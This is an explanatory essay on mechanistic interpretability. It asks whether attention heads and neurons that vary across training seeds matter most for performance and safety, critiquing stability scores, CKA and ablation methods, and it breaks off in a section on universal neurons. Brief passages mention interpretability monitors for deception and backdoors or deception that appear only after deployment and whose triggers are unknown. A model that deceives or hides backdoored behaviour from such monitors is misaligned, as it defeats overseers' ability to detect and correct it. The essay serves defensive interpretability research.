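# Are the Least Reproducible Parts of a Neural Network the Most Safety-Relevant?

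## What reproducible, important and safety-relevant mean for a part of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Developers choose its design and training data, start the weights at random values, and let a training algorithm change them until the network does its task well. If they repeat the procedure with a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices), they get a second network that usually performs about as well as the first. Some parts of the second network closely resemble parts of the first, and others have no obvious counterpart.

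Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as understanding these mechanisms well enough to evaluate, predict and control behaviour. Much of the interest comes from safety, since a model that behaves well in every test may still contain mechanisms for behaving badly in other situations. But researchers rarely check whether a mechanism they find in one trained copy of a model also exists in another.

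How much this matters depends on which parts vary. An explanation of one copy will mostly carry over to the next if the parts that differ do very little, but it may fail where people most want to rely on it if those parts do the critical work. For example, a monitor that watches one such part for signs of deception would need rebuilding after every retraining, and the new model might not have an equivalent part. This worry comes from *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), which found that in the deeper layers of small language models, the least reproducible attention heads tend to matter more for performance. But heads that matter for performance may not matter for safety, and which heads count as reproducible or important depends on how one measures them.

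### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer updates that vector by addition. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, layer l computes

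hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ

where h is the residual stream, a is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and f is the output of its feed-forward block.

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and copies a weighted mix of information from them into the current token's vector. Induction heads, for instance, let a model continue a sequence that has already appeared once in the same text. A neuron in the feed-forward block takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed direction, scaled by the result, back to the vector. Because all heads and neurons read from and add to the same vector, a later head can build on or cancel what an earlier head wrote. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all.

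Neurons, heads and layers are convenient units but may not be natural ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations seem to spread over more than one layer. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each represent one property of the input. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Other researchers trace circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

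### Why neuron 5 in one run is not neuron 5 in the next

Take a hidden layer with two neurons. The first reads the input x through weights u₁ and writes along v₁, the second reads through u₂ and writes along v₂, and σ is the nonlinear function. The layer's output is

v₁σ(u₁·x) + v₂σ(u₂·x)

Swapping the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, because the sum has the same two terms in the other order. The same holds for any reordering P of a layer of any size: W₂P⁻¹σ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x). A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings. Attention heads within a layer can be reordered in the same way.

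*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that if the starting weights within each layer are drawn independently from one distribution, training is equally likely to reach any reordered version of a given network. A unit's number therefore doesn't help match it to a unit in another run. Comparing unit 5 in one run with unit 5 in another could make two functionally identical networks look completely different.

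The standard way around this is to match units by what they do. Li and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, ran two image networks on the same inputs and paired units whose activations correlated. Another method is to match units by their weights. Neither method is always better, but activation matching worked in more of the settings compared in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024).

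A reproducibility score depends on which inputs the researcher uses, whether two units may share a partner, and how high a correlation counts as a match. Taking the best match from many candidates also inflates the score. Among several thousand neurons, even a meaningless unit will have a non-trivial correlation with at least one, so the score needs to be compared with a chance baseline. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the function is missing from the other run, because it may be spread over several units there.

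That last problem is a reason to compare whole representations and skip the pairing. The measure that comes up most often is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. Feed the same n inputs to both networks. Let X hold the first network's activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, let Y hold the second's, and subtract each column's mean. The linear version is

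CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. There is another way to read the same number. For each network, draw up a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs; CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1.

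CKA ignores any reordering of the neurons, rotation of the activation space or uniform rescaling, but not a transformation that stretches some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues didn't design it to ignore every invertible linear transformation because they proved that such a measure cannot tell two full-rank representations apart once the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. As Bali and colleagues caution, CKA can therefore understate the similarity of two runs that differ by a transformation it doesn't ignore.

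The opposite error, a high score for networks that differ, is probably worse for safety. CKA gives most of its weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Suppose two networks share one direction with variance 10, and each also has a direction with variance 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other. CKA is then 10² / (10² + 1²), or about 0.99, even though each unshared direction has a tenth of the variance of the shared one. A feature that is active on very few inputs usually carries little variance, so a high CKA for a layer is weak evidence that rare features recur.

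### Importance by removal

To find out how much a component matters, researchers usually disable it and see how much worse the model gets. The formula in Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, is a simple difference:

importance of A = loss with A ablated − loss of the intact model

Loss here measures prediction error. In language modelling, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and its unit is the nat.

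"Disabling" a component can mean several things, because later layers use its output and something has to replace it. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on another, randomly chosen input.

All of these have flaws. Zero is an arbitrary value, which the component may never produce in normal use. The mean can be artificial too. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the activations lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, where no real activation falls. Resampling supplies a real activation, but from a different input. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from these replacements. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement itself, which can feed the later layers false or incoherent information.

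To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least harm. They tested this on a well-studied task in GPT-2 small, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So most of the damage that the common methods measure on this task is spoofing. The methods also rank the components differently. The rank correlation with a more careful method, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matched prompt with different names, was 0.59 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling. A component that is important in one study may therefore be unremarkable in the next because the two teams replaced its output differently.

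Pruning permanently removes weights, heads or layers, often with further training afterwards so that the rest can adapt. Pruning with retraining shows what a network could do without, while ablation shows what the trained network currently depends on. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) makes this distinction and treats ablation results only as a guide to which parts are risky to remove. In the sequence-labelling networks of *Beyond receptive fields* (2026), the results of ablating a component and of retraining without it differed by roughly a factor of ten under some normalization schemes.

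### How redundancy hides importance

Suppose heads A and B write the same signal into the residual stream, and one copy is enough for the later layers. Ablating either head alone leaves the loss unchanged, but ablating both raises it by 2 nats. A study that removes one head at a time will give each an importance of zero, even though the model's performance depends heavily on the signal they write.

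Real models come fairly close to this. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that take both images and text, focusing on the attention heads that push a model towards answers learned in training when the picture shows something else. Qwen-VL 7B had 21 of these heads. In 85.5% of the examples where ablating the whole group changed the answer, ablating any single head did not. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Since redundancy differs this much between models, no fixed correction will repair scores that come from ablating one head at a time.

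Other components can also make up for a missing one without being copies of it. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated one layer of attention heads and saw a later layer appear to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's score. If ablating the head lowers that score by only 0.2, other components have made up the remaining 0.3.

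More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued that some later components always push against the ablated one, in proportion to its signal, and that removing it releases this push rather than causing another component to take over. In four language models, they varied the signal of the core neurons for a true-or-false task step by step. Of the 81 later directions that those neurons could reach, 68 responded along a reliable straight line, and 52 of these were counterweights, meaning that they opposed the core. On the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that they could test this way also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. This evidence comes from only two tasks, so the account may not cover every case of self-repair. But both explanations imply that ablation can understate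 what a component does in the intact model.

This can distort comparisons between reproducibility and importance. Suppose every training run produces two copies of one function and one copy of another function, in a form that varies between runs. Each duplicate is easy to match across networks and scores near zero when ablated alone. The single component is hard to match, but ablating it reveals its full importance. The variable component would therefore look more important than the stable ones even if the two functions mattered equally. Ablating groups of components together would check for this.

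### How average loss hides rare behaviour

Functional importance, measured as the average loss in performance, also differs from safety relevance, which is how much a component affects behaviour that could cause harm. Harmful behaviour may be very rare, so a component that strongly affects it may have little effect on average performance.

Suppose that a model uses some component on only 1 token in 10,000, and that removing it raises the loss by 5 nats on that token and has no effect elsewhere. That increase divides the probability of the correct token by about 148, for example from 74% to 0.5%, yet the average loss rises by only 5/10,000 = 0.0005 nats. Suppose also that removing a second component raises the loss by 0.01 nats on every token. This lowers the probability of each correct token by only about 1% of its value, but by average loss the second component is twenty times as important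 as the first. If the rare token is the point at which the model either refuses or starts to help with a weapon, the first component should rank higher for safety purposes.

This can be fixed by measuring the component on the inputs where it acts. Li and Janson define importance relative to a chosen set of inputs, so on a set containing only the rare tokens, the component's measured importance is the full 5 nats. This requires knowing what triggers the behaviour. For a hidden backdoor, or for deception that appears only after deployment, finding the trigger is most of the problem.

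Loss is only a proxy for harm. Removing one component could raise the loss on rare astronomical terms by 5 nats without affecting safety. Another component could switch the model from a harmless continuation to a harmful one that is about as likely in ordinary text, with little effect on the loss. To measure safety relevance, a study has to examine the model's behavior, such as whether it refuses, deceives, or carries out a dangerous request.

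### Four sources of variation

Studies of "different runs" do not all vary the same thing.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What a difference reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Design and data | Chance in the original training, from the starting weights and the order of the data |
| Fine-tuning seed | The pretrained model | Chance in the shorter training that adjusts its behaviour afterwards |
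| Seed of the interpretability tool | The model itself | Chance in the tool alone |
| Data or architecture | Varies by study | A real change of conditions, often with chance on top |

Pretraining takes a lot of compute, so experiments with many pretraining seeds mostly use small models. Sharkey and colleagues say that having several seeds available would help make a model a good standard object of study. Fine-tuning runs take less compute and are easier to compare because they start from the same weights. As long as fine-tuning changes those weights only a little, neuron 5 in one copy still corresponds to neuron 5 in another.

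The tool's seed is the easiest to overlook. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the known failings of sparse autoencoders, and this instability occurs even when the model is unchanged. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of code models, notes that the dictionaries of two models have no built-in correspondence. A feature found in only one model's dictionary may therefore reflect a difference between the models or just an accident of the autoencoder. Training two autoencoders with different seeds on the same model shows how much disagreement the tool produces by itself.

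### Strong and weak universality

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish strong universality, the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models that receive similar training, from weak universality, the claim that there are common principles but each model implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

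Their experiment shows the difference. They trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where doing one reordering and then another gives a third. By their analysis, the networks turned each element into a matrix, multiplied the matrices and read the answer off the product. Several families of matrices can be used for this. The main network relied on two of the six non-trivial families for five objects, but the families used, their number and the order in which they developed during training varied across seeds and settings. The researchers took this as evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. However, others have since explained the same kind of network differently, and Sharkey and colleagues cite this disagreement as a warning about interpretations that look convincing.

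*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It proposes that two runs learn the same features up to a rotation of the activation space, so the feature directions match only after that rotation is found and applied. If so, tools that work on activations should transfer between runs better than tools that work on weights or single components. The evidence so far comes from a toy transformer and a model with 70 million parameters.

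If the strong form holds, researchers can study a small model carefully and apply the results to large ones. If it fails, they will have to do much separate work for each new model, and Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the field should then focus on automated methods that can interpret the large models directly.

### Two links, not one

The idea that the least reproducible parts are the most safety-relevant combines two claims. The first is that the least reproducible parts are important. A study can test this by scoring each component's reproducibility, measuring how much the loss rises when the component is ablated, and checking whether the two are correlated, while accounting for redundancy. The second is that the important parts are the safety-relevant ones. Testing this requires measuring harmful behaviour as well as loss.

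Evidence for one link is not evidence for the other, and even evidence for both would not settle the conclusion. If variability and importance had a correlation of 0.5, and importance and safety relevance did too, the correlation between variability and safety relevance could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The conclusion could also be true even if neither link holds. Rare behaviours have little effect on the average loss, and training includes few examples of them that could lead two runs to the same solution, so the parts behind them might be variable and safety-relevant but look unimportant.

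## Attention heads that differ between training runs

Bali and colleagues trained 26 kinds of small language model from scratch with different seeds to see which attention heads recur. Twenty-four of these cover every combination of depth (2, 4 or 8 layers), heads per layer (8 or 16), feed-forward blocks (with or without) and training algorithm (Adam or AdamW). AdamW, as they used it, adds weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training. They trained each of the 24 kinds 50 times on 2 billion tokens of web text. The other two kinds are GPT-2 small with each algorithm, trained five times each on 9 billion tokens. In total, they trained 1,210 models, the largest with 124 million parameters.

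This is an unusually large number of seeds. The Pythia suite, a public family of language models used in several other seed studies, has nine for each of its smaller sizes. The tradeoff is that the study's models are all tiny by current standards.

### How the stability score works

On a given text, a head's attention pattern is a table. Row i holds the weights that the head gives to token i and to each earlier token, and the weights in a row add up to 1. Since the rows and columns stand for tokens of the same text in every run, the tables of two runs are directly comparable, with no need to align the networks' internal coordinates first. To score a head in one run, the anchor, Bali and colleagues go through four steps:

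1. Pick a prompt, and a candidate head from the same layer of a second run. Flatten both attention tables into long lists of numbers and take the cosine similarity of the lists.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every other head in that layer of the second run, and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat with each of the remaining runs, and average the best matches.

In symbols, with N runs and A_h(p) for the attention table of head h on prompt p:

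S(h) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ over other runs of [ max over heads h′ of ( mean over p of cos(A_h(p), A_h′(p)) ) ]

If a head's best matches in three other runs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its stability is their mean, 0.70. Because only the best match in each run counts, the order of the heads within a layer doesn't matter. Two anchor heads may have the same best match.

The score measures only where a head attends, so two heads that attend to the same word could match perfectly while writing quite different information into the residual stream. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats attention patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a head's function, and that seems right here too.

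The score also has no fixed value that means two heads are unrelated. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can only attend to itself, so the first row of the table is the same for every head and the cosine is always above zero. For example, a head that always attends to the first token behaves completely differently from one that always attends to the token just before the current one. Their tables still agree in the first two rows, so their cosine on a text of n tokens is 2/n, which is 0.40 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50. A head that spreads its attention evenly would score about 0.68 against either of them on 5 tokens and 0.30 on 50. A stability of 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score on the same prompts, and Bali and colleagues don't subtract such a baseline.

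### The dip in the middle layers

In the 8-layer model with feed-forward blocks and 8 heads per layer, average stability falls from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rises towards the output. The other deep models show a similar dip. Bali and colleagues found that the gap between a model's most and least stable layers is wider in deeper models, and that in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer lies between 40% and 80% of the way through. The gap is also a little wider with 8 heads per layer than with 16, which could be a real effect or could just reflect that a head has more chances of a good match among 16 candidates.

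Some of the dip might come from heads that form in different layers in different runs. Trott looked at heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine seeds each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In nearly every case the behaviour emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and the training curves of two seeds of the same model had an average correlation of 0.99. The heads' location was much less consistent than their timing, and in the smallest model they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4.

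*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) found the same split in the 14-million-parameter model for a more specific task, separating the senses of an ambiguous noun, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The head that attends most strongly from the noun to the modifier is in layer 3 in about half of the nine seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. In the main release of the model, disabling two such layer-3 heads reduced its ability to separate the senses more than disabling two control heads from the same layer.

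A score that compares heads only within the same layer would count such a head as poorly reproduced in about half of the other runs, even though all of them have one. To account for this, Bali and colleagues also let a head match any head in any layer. Scores rose slightly, as expected with more candidates, but the dip remained. Most heads' best matches were still at about the same depth, though those of middle-layer heads spread more into neighbouring layers. So movement between layers probably explains some of the dip, but not most of it.

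Bali and colleagues cut 20 prompts of 50 words down to 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5 words, and found that the dip in stability in the middle layers was much deeper for longer prompts. They attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in a longer text. But by the arithmetic above, two heads that differ in a fixed way get a lower cosine on a longer text even without this variety. Two heads that agree perfectly have a cosine of 1 at any length, so this effect would also appear mainly in the layers where heads already differ. Separating the two explanations would require a baseline from unrelated heads at each length. That baseline would be useful because deployed models read texts of many thousands of tokens, far longer than these prompts.

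### Are distinctive heads doing something new?

Heads within a middle layer also resemble each other less than heads within an early or late layer, which are much alike. Bali and colleagues measured this by averaging, for each head, the cosine similarity between its attention tables and those of the other heads in the same layer of the same run.

An unusual attention pattern doesn't have to mean an unusual computation, so this result isn't enough to show that the middle layers hold the computations most specific to each run. A head's contribution depends on what it copies as well as which tokens it attends to, and two heads with different patterns may bring in the same information when several tokens carry it.

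A more basic problem is that a head unlike its peers is harder to match. Suppose that each of the 8 heads in a layer independently takes on a common pattern with probability 1/2 and a particular rare pattern with probability 1/16. The chance that another run has at least one head with the common pattern is 1 − (1/2)⁸, or 99.6%. For the rare pattern it is 1 − (15/16)⁸, or about 40%. Small random differences between runs also make rare heads harder to match, because a common head has four rough copies in another run on average, and the best of four will usually be closer than a single copy.

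The dip in stability and the peak in distinctness are therefore partly the same observation and shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence. The instability is still real, since the rare pattern in the example is absent from 60% of runs. A distinct head can also be stable. If every run developed exactly one head of some special type, that head would be unlike its peers and perfectly reproducible. There is also some doubt about the top scores. If all the heads in layer 1 behave alike, their stability may be 1.0 only because any head there matches any other.

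One way to distinguish these cases would be to compare each head's best match in other runs with its best match among the other heads in its own run. If the match in another run is much closer, that run has learned the same specific head. If the two matches are about equally close, the layer just contains many similar heads.

### The residual stream looks steadier

Bali and colleagues suggest that models with very different heads perform alike because the differences partly disappear in the residual stream. They used CKA, a measure of similarity, to compare the stream between runs at each layer, just after the heads' output is added. The stream scored higher than the heads across model designs and training algorithms.

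There is good reason to expect the residual stream to differ less between runs than individual heads do, because it receives only the sum of what the heads write. If two heads each write half of a signal in one run and a single head writes all of it in another, the heads won't match but the sum will. The stream also carries information about the token itself, which is the same in every run.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because it measures the stream with CKA but the heads with the cosine similarity of their attention tables. A 0.9 on one scale doesn't necessarily mean more agreement than a 0.7 on the other. Standard CKA also gives inflated scores when there are many more features than samples. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates this with unrelated random matrices of 1,024 rows and between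 10 and 250,000 columns. Their standard CKA depends heavily on the number of columns, while a debiased version correctly finds no similarity. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports a similar failure on language-model representations, where adding noise or shuffling which items were matched raised the standard score.

Bali and colleagues used 100 prompts on models whose residual streams have 512 or 768 dimensions. If each prompt supplies one sample, two independent sets of random noise with 512 features would get a linear CKA of about 512/(512 + 100), or 0.84. The inflation is probably smaller for real activations, which concentrate in far fewer directions than noise does. Bali and colleagues also used a nonlinear variant of CKA, for which the figure would differ. The residual stream may well be more stable than the attention heads, but measuring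 the difference would require a debiased score and a measure applied in the same way to the stream and to the heads' outputs.

### Do unstable heads matter more?

The claim linking a head's reproducibility to its importance comes from an ablation experiment. Bali and colleagues took the anchor run of each design, set the output of one head at a time to zero, and measured the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on their 100 prompts. Within each layer, they correlated the heads' stability with the rise in perplexity. A negative correlation means the layer's less stable heads do more damage when removed. They describe the correlations for single layers as small and somewhat noisy, with an overall trend that becomes negative in deeper layers. They conclude that unstable heads matter increasingly with depth.

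Most of these models have 8 or 16 heads per layer, so each correlation rests on 8 or 16 points, too few for a precise estimate. An illustrative correlation of r = −0.3 from 8 heads shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Confidence intervals are usually calculated by transforming r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is roughly normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). Here z is −0.31 and the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.447, so the 95% interval for z is −0.31 ± 0.88. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from −0.83 to 0.51. The data would therefore fit a strong link between instability and importance, no link, or a fairly strong link in the opposite direction.

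| Heads behind the correlation | 95% interval when r = −0.3 |
|---|---|
| 8 (one layer of a small model) | −0.83 to 0.51 |
| 12 (one layer of GPT-2 small) | −0.75 to 0.33 |
| 16 (one layer of a wider model) | −0.69 to 0.23 |
| 400 (the same layer in 50 runs of 8 heads) | −0.39 to −0.21 |

With 8 heads, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 or below about -0.7 for its confidence interval to exclude zero. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume well-behaved data and ablation effects are often very uneven. With so few heads, a single one whose ablation does great damage can determine the correlation's sign.

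The finding still has some value, because a trend that recurs across many layers and designs is better evidence than any one of these correlations. Using each of the 50 runs as the anchor in turn would test it more precisely, and this needs no new training because Bali and colleagues have published the weights of all their models. The last row of the table shows roughly the interval this would give, though the true interval would be somewhat wider because heads from the same run aren't independent.

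The correlations compare heads only with others in the same layer, so even if the trend holds, it doesn't establish that the least reproducible heads in the whole network are the most important. Bali and colleagues come close to that conclusion when they write that "the most critical components for model performance may be the hardest to replicate". The least stable layers are in the middle, but the link between instability and importance strengthens towards the end, where average stability has started to recover. A head in layer 8 may therefore be unstable for its layer and still be easier to find in other runs than a typical head in layer 5.

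The correlations also can't show that unstable heads matter more in late layers than in early ones, which is how Bali and colleagues interpret them. A correlation has no units, so it doesn't measure how much ablating a head raises perplexity. A layer where ablations raise perplexity by between 0.1 and 0.2 could have a correlation of −0.9, while a layer where they raise it by between 10 and 20 has a correlation near zero. Bali and colleagues are more careful in their plain-language summary for the ICML machine-learning conference, where they limit the pattern to "some deeper layers" and call the unstable heads there "relatively more important".

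Some early heads seem to be critical and to recur across models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a small set of heads that many different tasks depend on. These heads are at similar positions in several Llama models and two Qwen models, usually in the first or second layer. Ablating them damages performance broadly and often makes the model repeat itself or produce gibberish. The models differ in more than their seed, so this isn't a clean test of reproducibility. A head's number within its layer should also be arbitrary in independent training runs, so the recurring positions may mean that some of these models are not independent. Still, the correlation between how reproducible a head is and how critical it is could well have one sign across a whole network and the opposite sign within its late layers.

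### Idle heads and missing backups

Even if the trend is real, it might have little to do with idiosyncratic computations. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trace this pattern, called an attention sink, partly to the rule that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still put its attention somewhere. They find that the first token's value vector, which is what the head would copy, is unusually small, so the head adds little. They count a head as a sink if the first token gets more than 30% of its attention on average. By that measure, 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and 99% of those in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 were sinks.

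Two heads from different runs will match almost perfectly if both put nearly all their attention on the first token, even if they do different things on the rare inputs that activate them. Removing either will usually change the average loss very little. A layer with several of these idle heads and a few active ones would then show the reported pattern, in which the less stable heads matter more, because the active heads' attention can vary more between runs. Recomputing stability without the first column of the attention tables would test this explanation. It can't fully explain the pattern, because at least one of the critical early heads in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* also attends overwhelmingly to the first token.

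Bali and colleagues removed only one head at a time, so redundancy could produce the same pattern, as in the earlier example of duplicated components.

Rivière and Trott repeated their ablations in the 410-million-parameter Pythia, which has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the smaller model. Removing the heads that seemed most likely to separate word senses had about a thirtieth of the effect it had in the smaller model, and in the final layers it did no more harm than removing control heads. Rivière and Trott suggest that the functions of the larger model's heads overlap. If single heads matter less as models grow, a link between stability and single-head importance in models of up to 124 million parameters may weaken in larger ones, or may be visible only when heads are studied in groups.

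The experiment provides no evidence either way about safety. ChatGPT wrote the 100 prompts under instructions to keep them safe and exclude content such as guidance for wrongdoing, and the models were not trained to refuse requests or follow instructions. Perplexity on harmless story openings and meeting notes can't show which heads would matter for a harmful act.

### What weight decay changes

Bali and colleagues noticed that layers with large query weights, which help set how strongly a head prefers one token to another, tend to be less stable. They give a correlation for each of the 26 designs, but eight of these are meaningless because they come from two-layer models, and a correlation computed from two points is always 1 or −1. The other 18 are all negative, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. That is reasonably consistent, but each uses only 4, 8 or 12 layers, and query weight size and stability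 may both just vary with depth.

If large weights cause instability, weight decay should reduce it, and the AdamW runs tested this. Stability rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward blocks, but only slightly in the shallow models that have them. Perplexity on a separate set of Wikipedia text stayed nearly the same. For GPT-2 small, the AdamW runs also used twice the learning rate of the Adam runs (0.0001 against 0.00005), so some of the gain there may come from the learning rate. The smaller models used the same learning rate with both optimizers, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-2.

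Weight decay could make runs more alike by simplifying their attention heads. A head's query and key matrices affect its preference for one token over another only through their product. In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) prove that penalizing the squared size of two matrices A and B, as weight decay does, leads to the same local minima as penalizing the sum of the singular values of their product ABᵀ. These singular values measure how strongly the product acts along each of its main directions. In a simplified linear model with penalty λ, a singular value s shrinks to s − λ, or to zero if it was smaller than λ. With λ = 0.4, for example, a singular value of 1.0 shrinks to 0.6 and one of 0.2 shrinks to zero. If chance mostly affects the weak directions, removing them would leave the heads of different runs with more in common. This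 last step is a guess, because Kobayashi and colleagues measured the rank of the matrices and not agreement between seeds.

Alternatively, the heads may score higher without agreeing any better. Suppose that a token can attend to just two others, and that one run scores the first 2 units higher before the softmax while another run scores the second 2 units higher. Their attention weights are (0.88, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.88), with a cosine of 0.27. If both gaps are halved, the weights become (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73), with a cosine of 0.65. The runs still rank the tokens in opposite order, but the cosine is higher because attention is flatter. Weight decay shrinks the parameters that produce these gaps, so some of the gain may come from flatter attention. Comparing which tokens each head ranks highest would avoid the problem.

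Idle heads may also contribute to the effect. Gu and colleagues found that, in models of about 60 million parameters, raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 (the value Bali and colleagues used) increased the share of attention-sink heads from 15.2% to 18.2%. This small increase could explain only a little of the effect. They also found that lower learning rates make sinks less pronounced, which in GPT-2 small would widen the gap between the two arms.

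Whatever the mechanism, the nearly unchanged perplexity suggests that much of the variation between heads is incidental. If each run's peculiar heads did something valuable that no other heads could do, pushing the runs towards a common solution should have worsened performance. But the form a head takes can be incidental even when its function is important. A model may need some head to carry information from one place to another, have several equally good ways to do it, and depend completely on whichever way it learned. Removing that head would then hurt performance in every run, even though no two runs have the same one. So the AdamW result is compatible with unstable heads being important, but it is evidence against the idea that they are unstable *because* they do something special.

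It also changes which numbers are relevant to deployed models. Kobayashi and colleagues note that GPT-3, LLaMA and LLaMA 2 all used a weight decay of 0.1, so Adam without decay is the unusual arm of the two, and its larger instability probably overstates the problem for such models. They also found that the loss of rank can harm language models, and that setting the decay for attention layers separately has advantages. A developer who increased weight decay to make heads more reproducible might therefore harm the model in ways that don't show up in the perplexity of small models. They would also still have to check whether the heads that a monitor relies on were among those that became more stable.

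## Neurons that recur across GPT-2 training runs

The evidence on neurons in feed-forward blocks suggests the opposite of the attention-head result. Few neurons recur between training runs, but those that do are usually easier to interpret, and removing them from GPT-2 small seems to do more damage than removing the rest.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) introduced the method behind this work. It compared five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained on the same data from different random seeds, by recording how every neuron responded to the same 100 million tokens. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so matching one copy against the other four takes nearly 39 billion correlations.

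### Excess correlation

For each neuron i in one run, Gurnee and colleagues find the neuron in another run whose activations correlate with it most closely. They then search again after randomly rotating the other run's layers, subtract the second result from the first, and average over the four other runs:

excess(i) = ¼ × Σ over other runs of [ max over neurons j of corr(i, j) − max over rotated neurons j′ of corr(i, j′) ]

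A rotated neuron is a random mix of all the neurons in its layer, so it carries the layer's information but not along the axes the network uses. Subtracting the rotated score therefore removes the part of a neuron's score that comes from searching through many candidates. Bali and colleagues' score for heads lacks this kind of baseline. If a neuron's best matches average 0.80 and its best rotated matches average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55.

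Gurnee and colleagues count a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, even a neuron with a perfect counterpart in every run would fail if its rotated baseline were above 0.5.

Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium, about 1.3%, passed. For these, the correlation with the best match was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar run than in the least similar one, so a neuron that recurs in one other run usually recurs in all four. The matching neurons also tend to be at similar depths.

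The share of neurons that recurred across training runs was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in the 160-million-parameter Pythia. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that the lower share in GPT-2 medium could come from the baseline, if the best rotated match improves faster with model size than the best real match. This can't fully explain the difference, because the Pythia model has as many neurons as GPT-2 small, yet its scores are distributed almost exactly like those of GPT-2 medium, so GPT-2 small may just be unusual.

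### What the recurring neurons do

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests to measure how much of a neuron's variation is explained by a simple property of the text. The most common type responds to one word or part of a word. These neurons are mostly in the first two layers and often have several near-duplicates. Some respond to single letters, and 18 of the 26 letters have such a neuron. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property such as negation, or a topic such as medicine or places in Canada.

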